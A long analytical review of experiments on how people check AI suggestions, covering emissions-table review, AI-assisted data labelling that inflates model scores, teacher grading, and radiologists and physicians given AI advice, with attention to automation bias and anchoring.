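Participants caught 82% of digit slips and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of rule violations. They did worst on a table from the phone company BlackBerry, where only 21% accepted the correct suggestion. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know that a company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from either the average emissions of the local power grid or those of the electricity it has contracted to buy.

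Participants did worse than chance on both of these difficult tables. This suggests that many shared the same misunderstanding of the rules, since people who were just unsure would have been right about half the time. The results also count against automation bias as the main explanation. About 69% accepted the AI's value when it broke a rule, but 79% overruled it on the BlackBerry table, where it was right. Someone who deferred to the AI whenever the rules became confusing would have accepted both values.

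These two tables also distort the overall rates. If each kind of error appeared on one of the four scored tables with a wrong suggestion, participants caught about 67% of the wrong values, an under-correction rate of 33%. Their accuracy over all seven tables was also about 67%, so they must have rejected about a third of the right values too. On the other five tables, they missed about 21% of errors and rejected about 10% of right values. They were therefore fairly good at telling wrong values from right ones on the tables they understood, with a d′ (the measure of discrimination) of about 2.1, compared with about 0.9 for all seven tables.

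The figures for each kind of error need some caution because they come from very few tables. A rule violation on a simpler table might have been easier to catch. The researchers also chose the ten tables partly by whether earlier non-expert annotators had agreed with each other and been right, so the tables are not a random sample from company reports. Beck and colleagues say that a different report might have been more informative than BlackBerry's.

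Still, Beck and colleagues point out that companies that report badly may benefit if errors survive review mainly where a report is unclear or incomplete. More careful checking might not help much, since participants spent about the same time on a table whether their verdict was right or wrong (55 seconds on average). They also spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones.

### The effect of having to type the correct value

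Participants who had to type a correct value marked fewer suggestions as wrong than those who only had to mark errors, as the researchers had predicted. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but the difference was not significant in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent.

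The paper's abstract mentions the additional missed errors but not the fall in over-correction. It presents the result as evidence that people took a shortcut to avoid work, which is plausible. But someone who read only the abstract would probably assume that the requirement made reviewing worse.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral dissertation containing an earlier version of the study, includes the full regression table, whose coefficients can be converted into rates. Averaged over the groups with and without a bonus and early errors, the typing requirement raised under-correction from 30.5% to 35.2% and lowered over-correction from 38.6% to 31.2%. These rates are predictions for the regression's reference group, Asian women under 35 who worked fast and scored below the median on attitudes towards AI. The rates would be different for other people, so the changes are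 more informative than the rates themselves.

In the dissertation's table, the coefficient for the requirement's effect on under-correction is small and not statistically significant, but it applies only to participants who had no bonus and whose first three suggestions were right. The estimated increase in under-correction was larger in each of the other three combinations of bonus and early suggestion accuracy, so the coefficient doesn't contradict the finding that people missed more errors under the requirement.

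The converted rates give a d′ of 0.80 without the typing requirement and 0.87 with it. The requirement therefore seems to have changed people's threshold for accepting a suggestion, while their ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones stayed about the same.

There are at least two possible reasons. The first, which Beck and colleagues had in mind, is that participants who suspected an error sometimes accepted the value to avoid typing another one. The second is that participants who have to supply a correct value must first find it. Someone who vaguely suspects that 533 is wrong may look through the table, find no better figure and conclude that 533 was right. This would reduce over-correction even if participants weren't trying to avoid effort. It could also increase under-correction, because someone who rightly suspects a rule violation may not know which figure should replace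 the value. The experiment can't separate these reasons, and both may have contributed.

At the rates above, the requirement reduces the total number of wrong verdicts if the AI is wrong on fewer than about 61% of suggestions. In the experiment the AI was wrong on 57% of the scored suggestions, close to that break-even point, which explains why accuracy hardly changed. With an AI that is usually right, the same shift would prevent many needless rejections and let through a few more of the AI's errors. This calculation may overstate the benefit, because most of the over-correction in the experiment came from the BlackBerry table. An organisation that cares mainly about missed errors has reason to avoid the requirement, and Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them.

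The requirement to type a correction is partly meant to get wrong values fixed, but the accuracy figures don't show how many were. Participants got credit for marking a wrong value as incorrect, whatever they typed in its place. The task was also short, and the researchers suspect that typing corrections would feel more burdensome after an hour than after nine minutes.

### Early errors and the bonus

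Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start reviewed the next seven much like those who saw three right ones, with no significant difference on any measure. Beck and colleagues had expected first impressions to matter, partly because Nourani and colleagues had found that people relied on a system more when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Leaving out participants who gave the same verdict on all ten tables did not change the main findings.

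Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three tables could not change, or may have judged each table afresh. A simpler explanation is that some of them never noticed the early errors. As the researchers describe the procedure, participants were not told whether their verdicts were right, so a person who accepted three wrong values would have thought the AI had started well. By contrast, the people who lost confidence in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting model had seen its mistakes.

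The experiment is large enough to rule out a large effect of early errors but not a small one. Among participants with no bonus and no typing requirement, the estimates in Beck's table are consistent with early errors either lowering or raising under-correction by about four percentage points.

The bonus also had no clear effect. Participants offered it marked slightly more values as wrong but were no more accurate. This may be partly because it was worth very little. Only the top 10% won the £0.75, so the average participant could expect about 7.5 pence, or 4% of the basic fee, and many may have thought they had no chance of winning. A larger payment that everyone could earn might have worked better, so the result is weak evidence against paying for accuracy in general.

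Beck and colleagues think participants may already have been doing their best. They report that some wrote to say they enjoyed the work, and that people often spent longer on a screen than expected. The large differences between tables also suggest that few participants were clicking through without reading. More effort would not have helped someone who did not understand the two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions.

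The time data suggest that participants did not all try equally hard. In Beck's regression, the fastest quarter missed considerably more errors than the rest, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes. Beyond that quarter, extra time made little difference, which may be why the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. If a bonus slowed anyone down, it would probably be the fast workers. But some of them may have been less skilled, and the experiment did not assign anyone to work quickly or slowly.

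The dissertation also reports that people who had both the bonus and the typing requirement made especially few corrections. This is odd, because a payment for accuracy should have made them less inclined to avoid the typing. The result may well be due to chance. Beck tested 16 such combined effects, and only two, the drop in corrections and the drop in over-corrections, were significant at the 5% level. These two largely overlap, since every over-correction also counts as a correction. The later preprint reports that including the combined effects did not meaningfully change the main results.

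### Attitudes towards AI

Participants who were more favourable towards AI in the survey missed more errors a week later. The less favourable half marked more values as wrong, including more of the correct ones, but were more accurate overall. The September 2025 preprint called the favourable group's behaviour "dangerous overreliance". Beck and colleagues used milder wording in the abstract of the journal version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, where they wrote that this group "more often accepted incorrect AI suggestions".

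The rates below, converted from the coefficients in Beck's table, show how large the difference was. They are again for the regression's reference group, so the last two comparisons start from the same figures.

| Comparison | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only marking errors | 30.5% | 38.6% | 0.80 |
| Typing the correct value | 35.2% | 31.2% | 0.87 |
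| Less favourable to AI | 32.9% | 34.9% | 0.83 |
| More favourable to AI | 40.3% | 32.3% | 0.71 |
| Fastest quarter | 32.9% | 34.9% | 0.83 |
| Second-slowest quarter | 20.3% | 38.8% | 1.12 |

People who were favourable to AI were more willing to accept suggestions and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. General suspicion therefore explains only part of the sceptics' advantage.

The sceptics were more accurate only because so many of the suggestions were wrong. At the rates in the table, sceptical reviewers make fewer wrong verdicts in total than more favourable reviewers only if the AI is wrong on more than about a quarter of suggestions. Below that level, sceptics would still be the better choice if rejecting a value only sent it to a reliable second checker.

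It is also unclear whether the attitudes caused the difference. The researchers assigned the typing requirement at random, but could not do the same with opinions of AI. People who like AI may also have less experience with company reports or be less inclined to double-check things in general. The regression adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but not for education or knowledge of emissions accounting. Making reviewers more sceptical, for instance by warning them about AI errors, might therefore not change how many errors they catch.

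The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half of those who had. They may have been more favourable to AI, but people who return for a second job a week later may also be more conscientious than average. If so, the surveyed participants are a slightly unusual group, and the size of the attitude effect could differ among other online workers. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may miss errors when they check the output of their own systems. The concern is reasonable, but they tested only online workers in the United States, and an expert may know enough about the subject to make up for being too trusting.

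The preprint and the journal abstract both call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The regression in the dissertation does not support this. People in the half with more favourable attitudes had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong value than people in the other half. The odds were about twice as high for Black participants as for Asian participants, a difference the study can't explain. They were 42% to 48% lower for the three slower quarters of participants than for the fastest quarter. Attitudes could still account for more of the overall variation than ethnicity does, because a contrast between two ethnic groups may involve few participants and because splitting people at the median discards some information about their attitudes. Supporting the claim would require comparing how much variation each factor explains, which can't be done from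 the coefficients alone.

In a summary on Eckman's website, Beck and colleagues go further and conclude that "who does the reviewing matters more than how the AI performs". The experiment did not test this, because everyone saw the same seven scored suggestions and the AI's performance varied only on the first three tables. Catch rates also differed much more between suggestions than between reviewers with different attitudes. The catch rate was about 50 percentage points lower for a broken rule than for a swapped digit, but only about seven points lower for the more favourable half of the participants than for the less favourable half.

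## Experiments on labelling data with AI-suggested labels

Experts had already worked out the right answers for the emissions tables, so the researchers could count every error that participants missed. Professional data labellers usually have no answer key, because their labels will be used as the answer key. A team that pays people to label 10,000 sentences will typically train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. If those people corrected a machine's labels, the errors they accepted are in both the training data and the answers treated as correct in the test.

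Correcting machine-suggested labels is a practice older than language models. In the early 1990s, annotators on the Penn Treebank project, which marked up a large body of English text with its grammar, corrected the output of a program. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, recount that labelling by hand took these annotators twice as long as correcting, doubled their disagreements and raised their error rate by about half. Berzak, Huang and colleagues note in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) that projects for German, French and Arabic copied the method.

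Language models can now suggest labels of almost any kind. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes a shift from people producing labels to people verifying labels produced by a machine. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling system, describes the same shift.

In a 2024 contest for search systems, assessors from the US standards institute NIST judged how relevant passages were to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one arrangement in which the assessors saw a language model's grade for each passage and received the passages sorted by that grade. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) lists contest entries' scores based on human judgements made by post-editing, which means correcting a model's suggestions. Several of those entries have GPT-4o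 in their names. If a related model also suggests the judgements, it influences both the entries and the judgements used to score them.

Researchers know that they shouldn't evaluate a model on labels it influenced. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) expect this practice to become more common anyway, as more systems have people approve a model's output. Those approved labels will be the cheapest ones a firm can use to measure its model's accuracy.

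### Errors that follow the machine

Fort and Sagot had two people assign one of 36 grammatical tags to each word of English text. The annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand and later corrected machine tags for the same sentences. Half of the machine tags came from a program that was 96.4% accurate, and half from one that was 81.6% accurate.

The weaker annotator was more accurate with either program than by hand, improving from 94.1% to 97.1% with the good one. The stronger annotator stayed at about 98% with the good program but fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the poor one. Fort and Sagot blame lapses in concentration because the mistakes were so obvious, and both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions. The suggestions also saved a lot of time. The stronger annotator needed about 7.5 minutes to label ten sentences by hand and 2.5 minutes with the good program.

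The kind of error also changed. Working by hand, the stronger annotator made scattered mistakes. When correcting the good program's tags, the same person marked four past participles as adjectives, a typical mistake of that program. Fort and Sagot conclude that annotators' errors are more random when they work unaided and more systematic when they correct a program's suggestions. The evidence is thin, since it rests on four words from one person, and the other annotator confused participles with adjectives nine times without any help. Later experiments with more text support their conclusion.

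### How assisted labels inflate a score

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to label the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India with topics from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already in place. Between them, the experts labelled each of the four interviews both ways.

The experts' agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its labels. On this scale, 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The experts also worked faster with the labels, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. These speeds exclude one expert whom interruptions had slowed down.

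Choi and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against the experts' labels, which they treated as correct. GPT-4's precision, the share of its labels that the expert had also chosen, was 44.0% against the unaided labels and 71.4% against the assisted ones. Its recall, the share of the experts' labels that it had also chosen, rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. Both comparisons used the same GPT-4 labels, so the scores rose only because the experts' labels were different.

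The size of the effect is uncertain, because agreement rose by more than 40 points on two interviews but by only about 10 on the other two. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but their test treats the 176 paragraphs per condition as independent observations, even though they come from four people and four interviews.

Suggestions may also narrow what people look for. In an earlier stage, two of the experts drew up a list of topics using GPT-4's list and ended with 12, mostly by merging or deleting its suggestions. The two who worked without it ended with 27. The final list, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance.

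The inflation follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model labels 100 items and gets 80 right. Reviewers correct 12 of its 20 errors, accept the other 8 and leave the right labels alone. If their labels become the answer key, the model matches it on 88 items and appears to be 88% accurate. In the notation used earlier (e for the AI's error rate, u for under-correction and o for over-correction):

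measured accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − o) + e·u

This is the reviewers' acceptance rate. Under-correction raises the score and over-correction lowers it. If these reviewers had also rejected 10% of the right labels, the two effects would cancel, and the model's score would match its true accuracy of 80% by coincidence.

Comparisons between models are distorted more. A perfect model would score only 92% on the same key, because the key is wrong on the 8 items where reviewers accepted an error. Its lead over the model that suggested the labels would shrink from 20 points to 4. Another model that was also 80% accurate, but made its 20 mistakes on different items, would score 72%, which is 16 points below the suggesting model even though the two are equally accurate.

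Berzak and colleagues found this pattern with two parsers, programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. They made three answer keys for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For the first, one person labelled each sentence from scratch and a second person corrected the result. For each of the other two, people corrected the output of a different parser. The scores below are the percentage of words for which the parser got both the link and its type right.

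| Answer key | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, corrected | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers score the same on the human answer key, but each clearly outscores the other on the key made from its own output. Each also scores higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human key, probably because the parsers share some mistakes. A researcher with only one of the machine-based keys would have wrongly concluded that one parser was better.

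These reviewers were students with two months of training and several months of labelling experience. They had to mark every word as approved or corrected, so they could not skip a label.

Some of the higher score may be deserved, since a parser can be right where a person was wrong. To check, Berzak and colleagues had another annotator judge the words on which the keys differed, without knowing which key each label came from. The judges preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of cases, so the machine-based keys were still better in more than a third of them. The judges preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser had suggested, but were almost evenly split when both parsers had suggested it.

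The problem remains even when people are left out. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that when the same language model reordered a system's search results and then graded them, the grades were inflated and no longer matched human judges' ranking of the best systems.

### Labels on which people reasonably differ

Schroeder and colleagues chose a task with less guidance than labelling grammar, where trained people can look up the rules. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, some held in New York about Covid-19 vaccination and some in Boston before a mayoral election. The New York excerpts had 20 possible labels, such as "getting back to normal" as a reason for vaccination. Five workers read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

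One group saw no suggestions. A second saw the words "Suggested tags" followed by a model's labels, a third saw the same line with a statement that the tags came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted. Most of the suggestions came from GPT-4, and some came from the open model Llama.

When workers saw no suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested for the New York excerpts. When suggestions were on the screen, the majority chose between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's average score was 0.44 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

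The majority vote probably made the shift look larger than the change in any one person. If each worker had a 45% chance of choosing a suggested label, three or more out of five would choose it 41% of the time. If each worker's chance rose to 70%, the majority would choose it 84% of the time. Real labels are not equally popular, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how voting can amplify a moderate effect on each worker when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

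The narrow range from 81% to 87% fits anchoring better than automation bias, a special trust in machines. Workers took up the suggestions about as readily when the line did not mention AI, though some may have guessed where the tags came from. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, too, nobody told the reviewers whether a label came from a parser or a person.

GPT-4's text suggestions changed what a reader would conclude from the labelled data. Workers without suggestions found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. Workers with the suggestions found 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

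The suggestions saved no time, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted they would. Workers on the New York excerpts averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though with suggestions they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful these were. Workers reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task when they had suggestions. But their failure rate on questions that tested basic understanding did not change significantly, so the added confidence may not reflect better work.

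*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) quotes an experiment with the search contest's data in which having people edit a model's relevance labels did "not appear to have obvious tangible benefits over fully automatic processes".

### Students who kept correcting the model

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from the one that ran the emissions experiment. In this study, 21 students labelled German tweets as supporting, opposing or merely mentioning the government's pandemic measures, or as unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and the other seven saw suggestions from a model that, in the second round, also learned from their own earlier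 labels.

The students accepted suggestions at about the same rate in both rounds, which suggests they didn't grow complacent. The first assisted group accepted 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, and the other group accepted 68% and 69%. The students often corrected the model when it treated an unrelated tweet as a comment on government policy, as it did with one about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit.

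The students corrected the model's suggestions too often on the 60 tweets used to check quality. Those tweets came from the 200 that had trained the model, so 97% of the suggestions in the first assisted group and 94% in the second were right. The students in these groups labelled 91% and 83% of the tweets correctly, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They still did better than unaided students, who got 71% right. Much of this improvement came from the unusually good suggestions, since the model was right on only 68% of tweets it had not trained on.

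The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choi and colleagues' policy experts kept 71% of GPT-4's labels, almost the same share as the first group of students. Choi and colleagues called this anchoring, and had reason to, because unaided experts would have chosen only 44% of those labels. Beck, Lee and colleagues called it remaining critical, but they report no comparison with unaided labelling for the new tweets, where the model made most of its mistakes.

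A stable acceptance rate is weak evidence of good judgement, since random rejections can also produce one. The researchers also removed a student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly everything. This was reasonable for building a dataset, but it excluded the clearest case of under-correction from the analysis.

Some real differences between the studies probably remain, and the quality of the suggestions may be one reason. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found that the effort people put into correcting labels for an Alsatian dialect depended on how good the machine's labels seemed to them. But people may misjudge that quality. GPT-4's labels influenced Choi's experts most on the two interviews where those labels differed most from what unaided experts chose.

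Training explains less than one might expect about who is influenced by suggestions. Fort and Sagot cite earlier work on Hindi and Bangla in which untrained annotators were more easily influenced than trained ones. But the German students had received only written guidelines, whereas Berzak's annotators had months of practice and Choi's were specialists. In both of those more experienced groups, labels still moved towards the machine's suggestions.

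Subjectivity seems the more likely explanation. A reader can immediately see that a celebrity's protective suit is not government policy, but someone deciding whether a speaker "based decisions on data" has little reason to reject a plausible "yes" from the AI. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments varied subjectivity while keeping the people and the suggestions the same.

### Why agreement with the AI is not always an error

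Researchers can check an emissions figure against the table, but they have no similar way to check a subjective label. A reviewer who accepts a suggested label that they would not have chosen alone may have made a mistake, but they may also have adopted another reasonable reading or noticed something they would have missed. Without an agreed answer, researchers cannot calculate an under-correction rate and can only measure how much the suggestions changed people's labels.

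Labels that people choose without AI suggestions are not always better than a model's. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models independently use 72 codes to label messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. None of them saw suggestions. The people's choices overlapped with each other more than with the models' (0.52 against 0.30, where 1 means identical sets), and a conventional evaluation would have counted this against the models. An education researcher then compared pairs of human and model label sets without knowing which was which, and preferred the human set in 265 cases and the model's in 250.

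Despite that near-tie, the results differed widely between codes. When only the human coders or only the models had applied "tiered scaffolding", meaning support adjusted to students' levels, the judge endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. For "inquiry and deep questions", the judge endorsed 23% of the human uses and 65% of the models'. In this judge's opinion, reviewers who moved towards the models' labels would therefore have improved some codes and made others worse. Liu and colleagues had only one judge and typically about 18 disputed cases per code, and another expert might have sided with the human coders more often.

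The correct label can also change when the guidelines change. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) relabelled sentences for the language-learning company Duolingo by what each sentence reveals about its speaker. Under the revised guidelines, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer marks the speaker as vegetarian. For the speaker's gender, old and new labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese, though the team had deliberately picked many disputed sentences. A reviewer scored against the old English labels could have been marked wrong for an answer the company now considers right. With Choi and Schroeder's results in mind, Gao and colleagues had annotators judge each sentence before considering any model output.

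Even reasonable suggestions can remove useful disagreement from the data. Munir and colleagues argue that disagreement between labellers often reflects real ambiguity or differences in experience, and that treating it as noise discards information. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the labels were highlighted in advance. Someone who saw only the second figure would think the excerpts much less ambiguous than unaided workers found them. Both 4 and 19 could be reasonable counts of the New Yorkers who based their decision on data, but the 19 partly reflects GPT-4's reading, so it can't serve as independent evidence that GPT-4 reads the excerpts as people do.

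## Experiments on grading, diagnosis, hiring and court decisions

A wrong grade, diagnosis or court judgment harms a particular person straight away, whereas a wrong label in a dataset does harm through the models that people later train or test on it. Organisations usually count on a trained professional to catch these errors, and researchers have tested teachers, doctors and law students in this role. Some let most of the wrong suggestions through, while others caught most of them. Some doctors also gained almost nothing from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

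### The same wrong score from a colleague or an AI

The emissions experiment did not show how much the word "AI" matters. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated its effect by showing teachers the same wrong score, attributed either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system.

The 1,339 participants were working teachers in Greece. Each saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always deliberately wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to the four combinations, and each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

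The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone was 3 points off.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Score from a colleague | Score from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Score too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the score was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if the score was labelled as an AI's. The paper reports a 22% increase, based on a difference of 0.30 points after adjustment for the teacher's subject, county, age, experience and other factors. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise and, on its own, does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but a test that combined both versions found that the label's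 effect depended on the direction of the error.

The paper's summary says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", meaning equally well under the two labels. Their final grades were further from the fair one when the score was too lenient than when it was too harsh, under both labels. The paper's introduction also says that teachers who doubted the AI fully closed the gap in the lenient version, which doesn't fit an average distance of 1.8 points. Dolan (2026) repeats the claim in a news report, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

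These averages don't show how many teachers under-corrected. Half might have left the 5 alone while the other half fixed it completely, or everyone might have moved it halfway. It's also unclear how much seeing the 5 influenced teachers, because no group graded the work without seeing a score. Some teachers may give marks for effort or be reluctant to give anyone a 2. The experiment does measure the effect of the label well, and that effect is small compared with the error teachers left in place when the score was attributed to a colleague.

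The label had a significant effect on harsh scores among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), those in the humanities (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). It had no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science teachers or those less confident in their technological skills. These estimates compare how each group treated an AI's score with how the same group treated a colleague's, so younger teachers could show a large difference because they were especially good at correcting colleagues. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* therefore goes beyond the evidence when it describes the younger, better-qualified and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues also warn that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including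 the one by age.

Most of these teachers did not want AI to grade. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated their willingness to let it grade at −1.03 on average and its ethical acceptability at −1.33, although 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. Dolan quotes one of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". This may not contradict the emissions experiment, where people less favourable to AI caught more errors, because the Greek study compares the group's average opinion with its average behaviour. Distrustful teachers may still have corrected more than trusting ones.

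The teachers' objections also had little to do with accuracy. Three in four of the written comments that expressed reservations were about moral issues, such as an AI's inability to consider a pupil's illness or family circumstances. A teacher with these objections could still assume that an AI had counted the correct answers properly.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. They asked teachers to rate the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities, and estimated how much of the label's effect each rating explained. Perceived ability appeared to account for 73% of the effect on harsh scores and perceived responsibility for 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately. I find this explanation hard to accept as it stands. It works only if the AI label raised the grader's perceived ability, but teachers rated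 the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one. They also gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged had a reason to rate its source highly.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

The teachers had a list of which answers were correct, but people reading scans have to judge the image. Wrong suggestions have had much larger effects on scan reading.

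*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the category already on the screen came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

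| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point difference in the table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions instead of unaided reading. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, the right suggestions would have added about 15 percentage points and the wrong ones would have taken away about 45. Only the 45-point drop would represent errors that the AI led people into.

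The radiologists departed from about a fifth of the right suggestions, so they weren't copying blindly, but they were poor at choosing which suggestions to reject. Inexperienced readers gave the suggested category about 80% of the time when it was right, and gave a wrong category about 80% of the time when it was wrong. If that wrong category was always the suggested one, their discrimination (d′) was zero. Some readers probably made other mistakes, so the true value would be somewhat higher. For very experienced readers, d′ was at least 0.8.

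A smaller experiment supports the finding about experience and, unlike the mammography experiment, also tested readers without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature that resembles an aneurysm, such as a normal widening where a vessel branches off. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times.

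That pattern is striking, but it comes from only nine people, and one unusually sceptical expert could have produced much of it. Experience seems to help, but it doesn't reliably protect readers from wrong suggestions. The very experienced readers in the mammography experiment got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* bears on whether training in AI also helps. It reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in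 the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians with the unaltered recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group with planted errors. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the averages were 84.9% and 73.3%. These figures cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, and the unaltered group did equally well on both sets of three, the planted errors cut correct first diagnoses on the affected cases from about 90% to about 62%. With the trial's larger, adjusted difference, the 62% would be about 54%.

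So these physicians were probably still right in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong, far more often than the inexperienced radiologists were. One reason may be that they didn't have to look at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the physicians who never opened a recommendation couldn't be misled by it. The effect on those who did was presumably larger than the average effect.

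The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented many errors or none, although some people take the trial as proof that AI training fails. It also had no group without AI, so, like the mammography experiment, it shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, but not how either compares with no advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, found that those who also saw a reliability rating for each recommendation scored higher, so the course had left room for improvement.

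### Doctors who used good advice too little

A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* compared physicians with and without a language model, which the Pakistani trial did not do. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All had their usual resources, and half also had the model, whose answers contained no planted errors. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

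A physician who had handed in the model's answers unchanged would therefore have done much better than the typical physician who used it. This doesn't show that the physicians rejected good advice, because they had access to a model rather than a finished recommendation. Some may have asked it very little or asked the wrong questions.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers and the rest from a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and gave the probability of various findings. They saw each X-ray on screen either alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's probabilities, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a real model that uses only the image, and the researchers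 did not add errors to its predictions.

The researchers used the average judgement of five chest specialists as the standard of correctness. Specialists can be wrong, but many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. The main results held when the researchers constructed the standard in several other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Clinical history improved their accuracy, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%.

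The average effect was flat because the AI helped radiologists in some cases and hurt them in others. They improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was intermediate. The AI also tended to help when they would have been unsure without it, and to hurt when they would have been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

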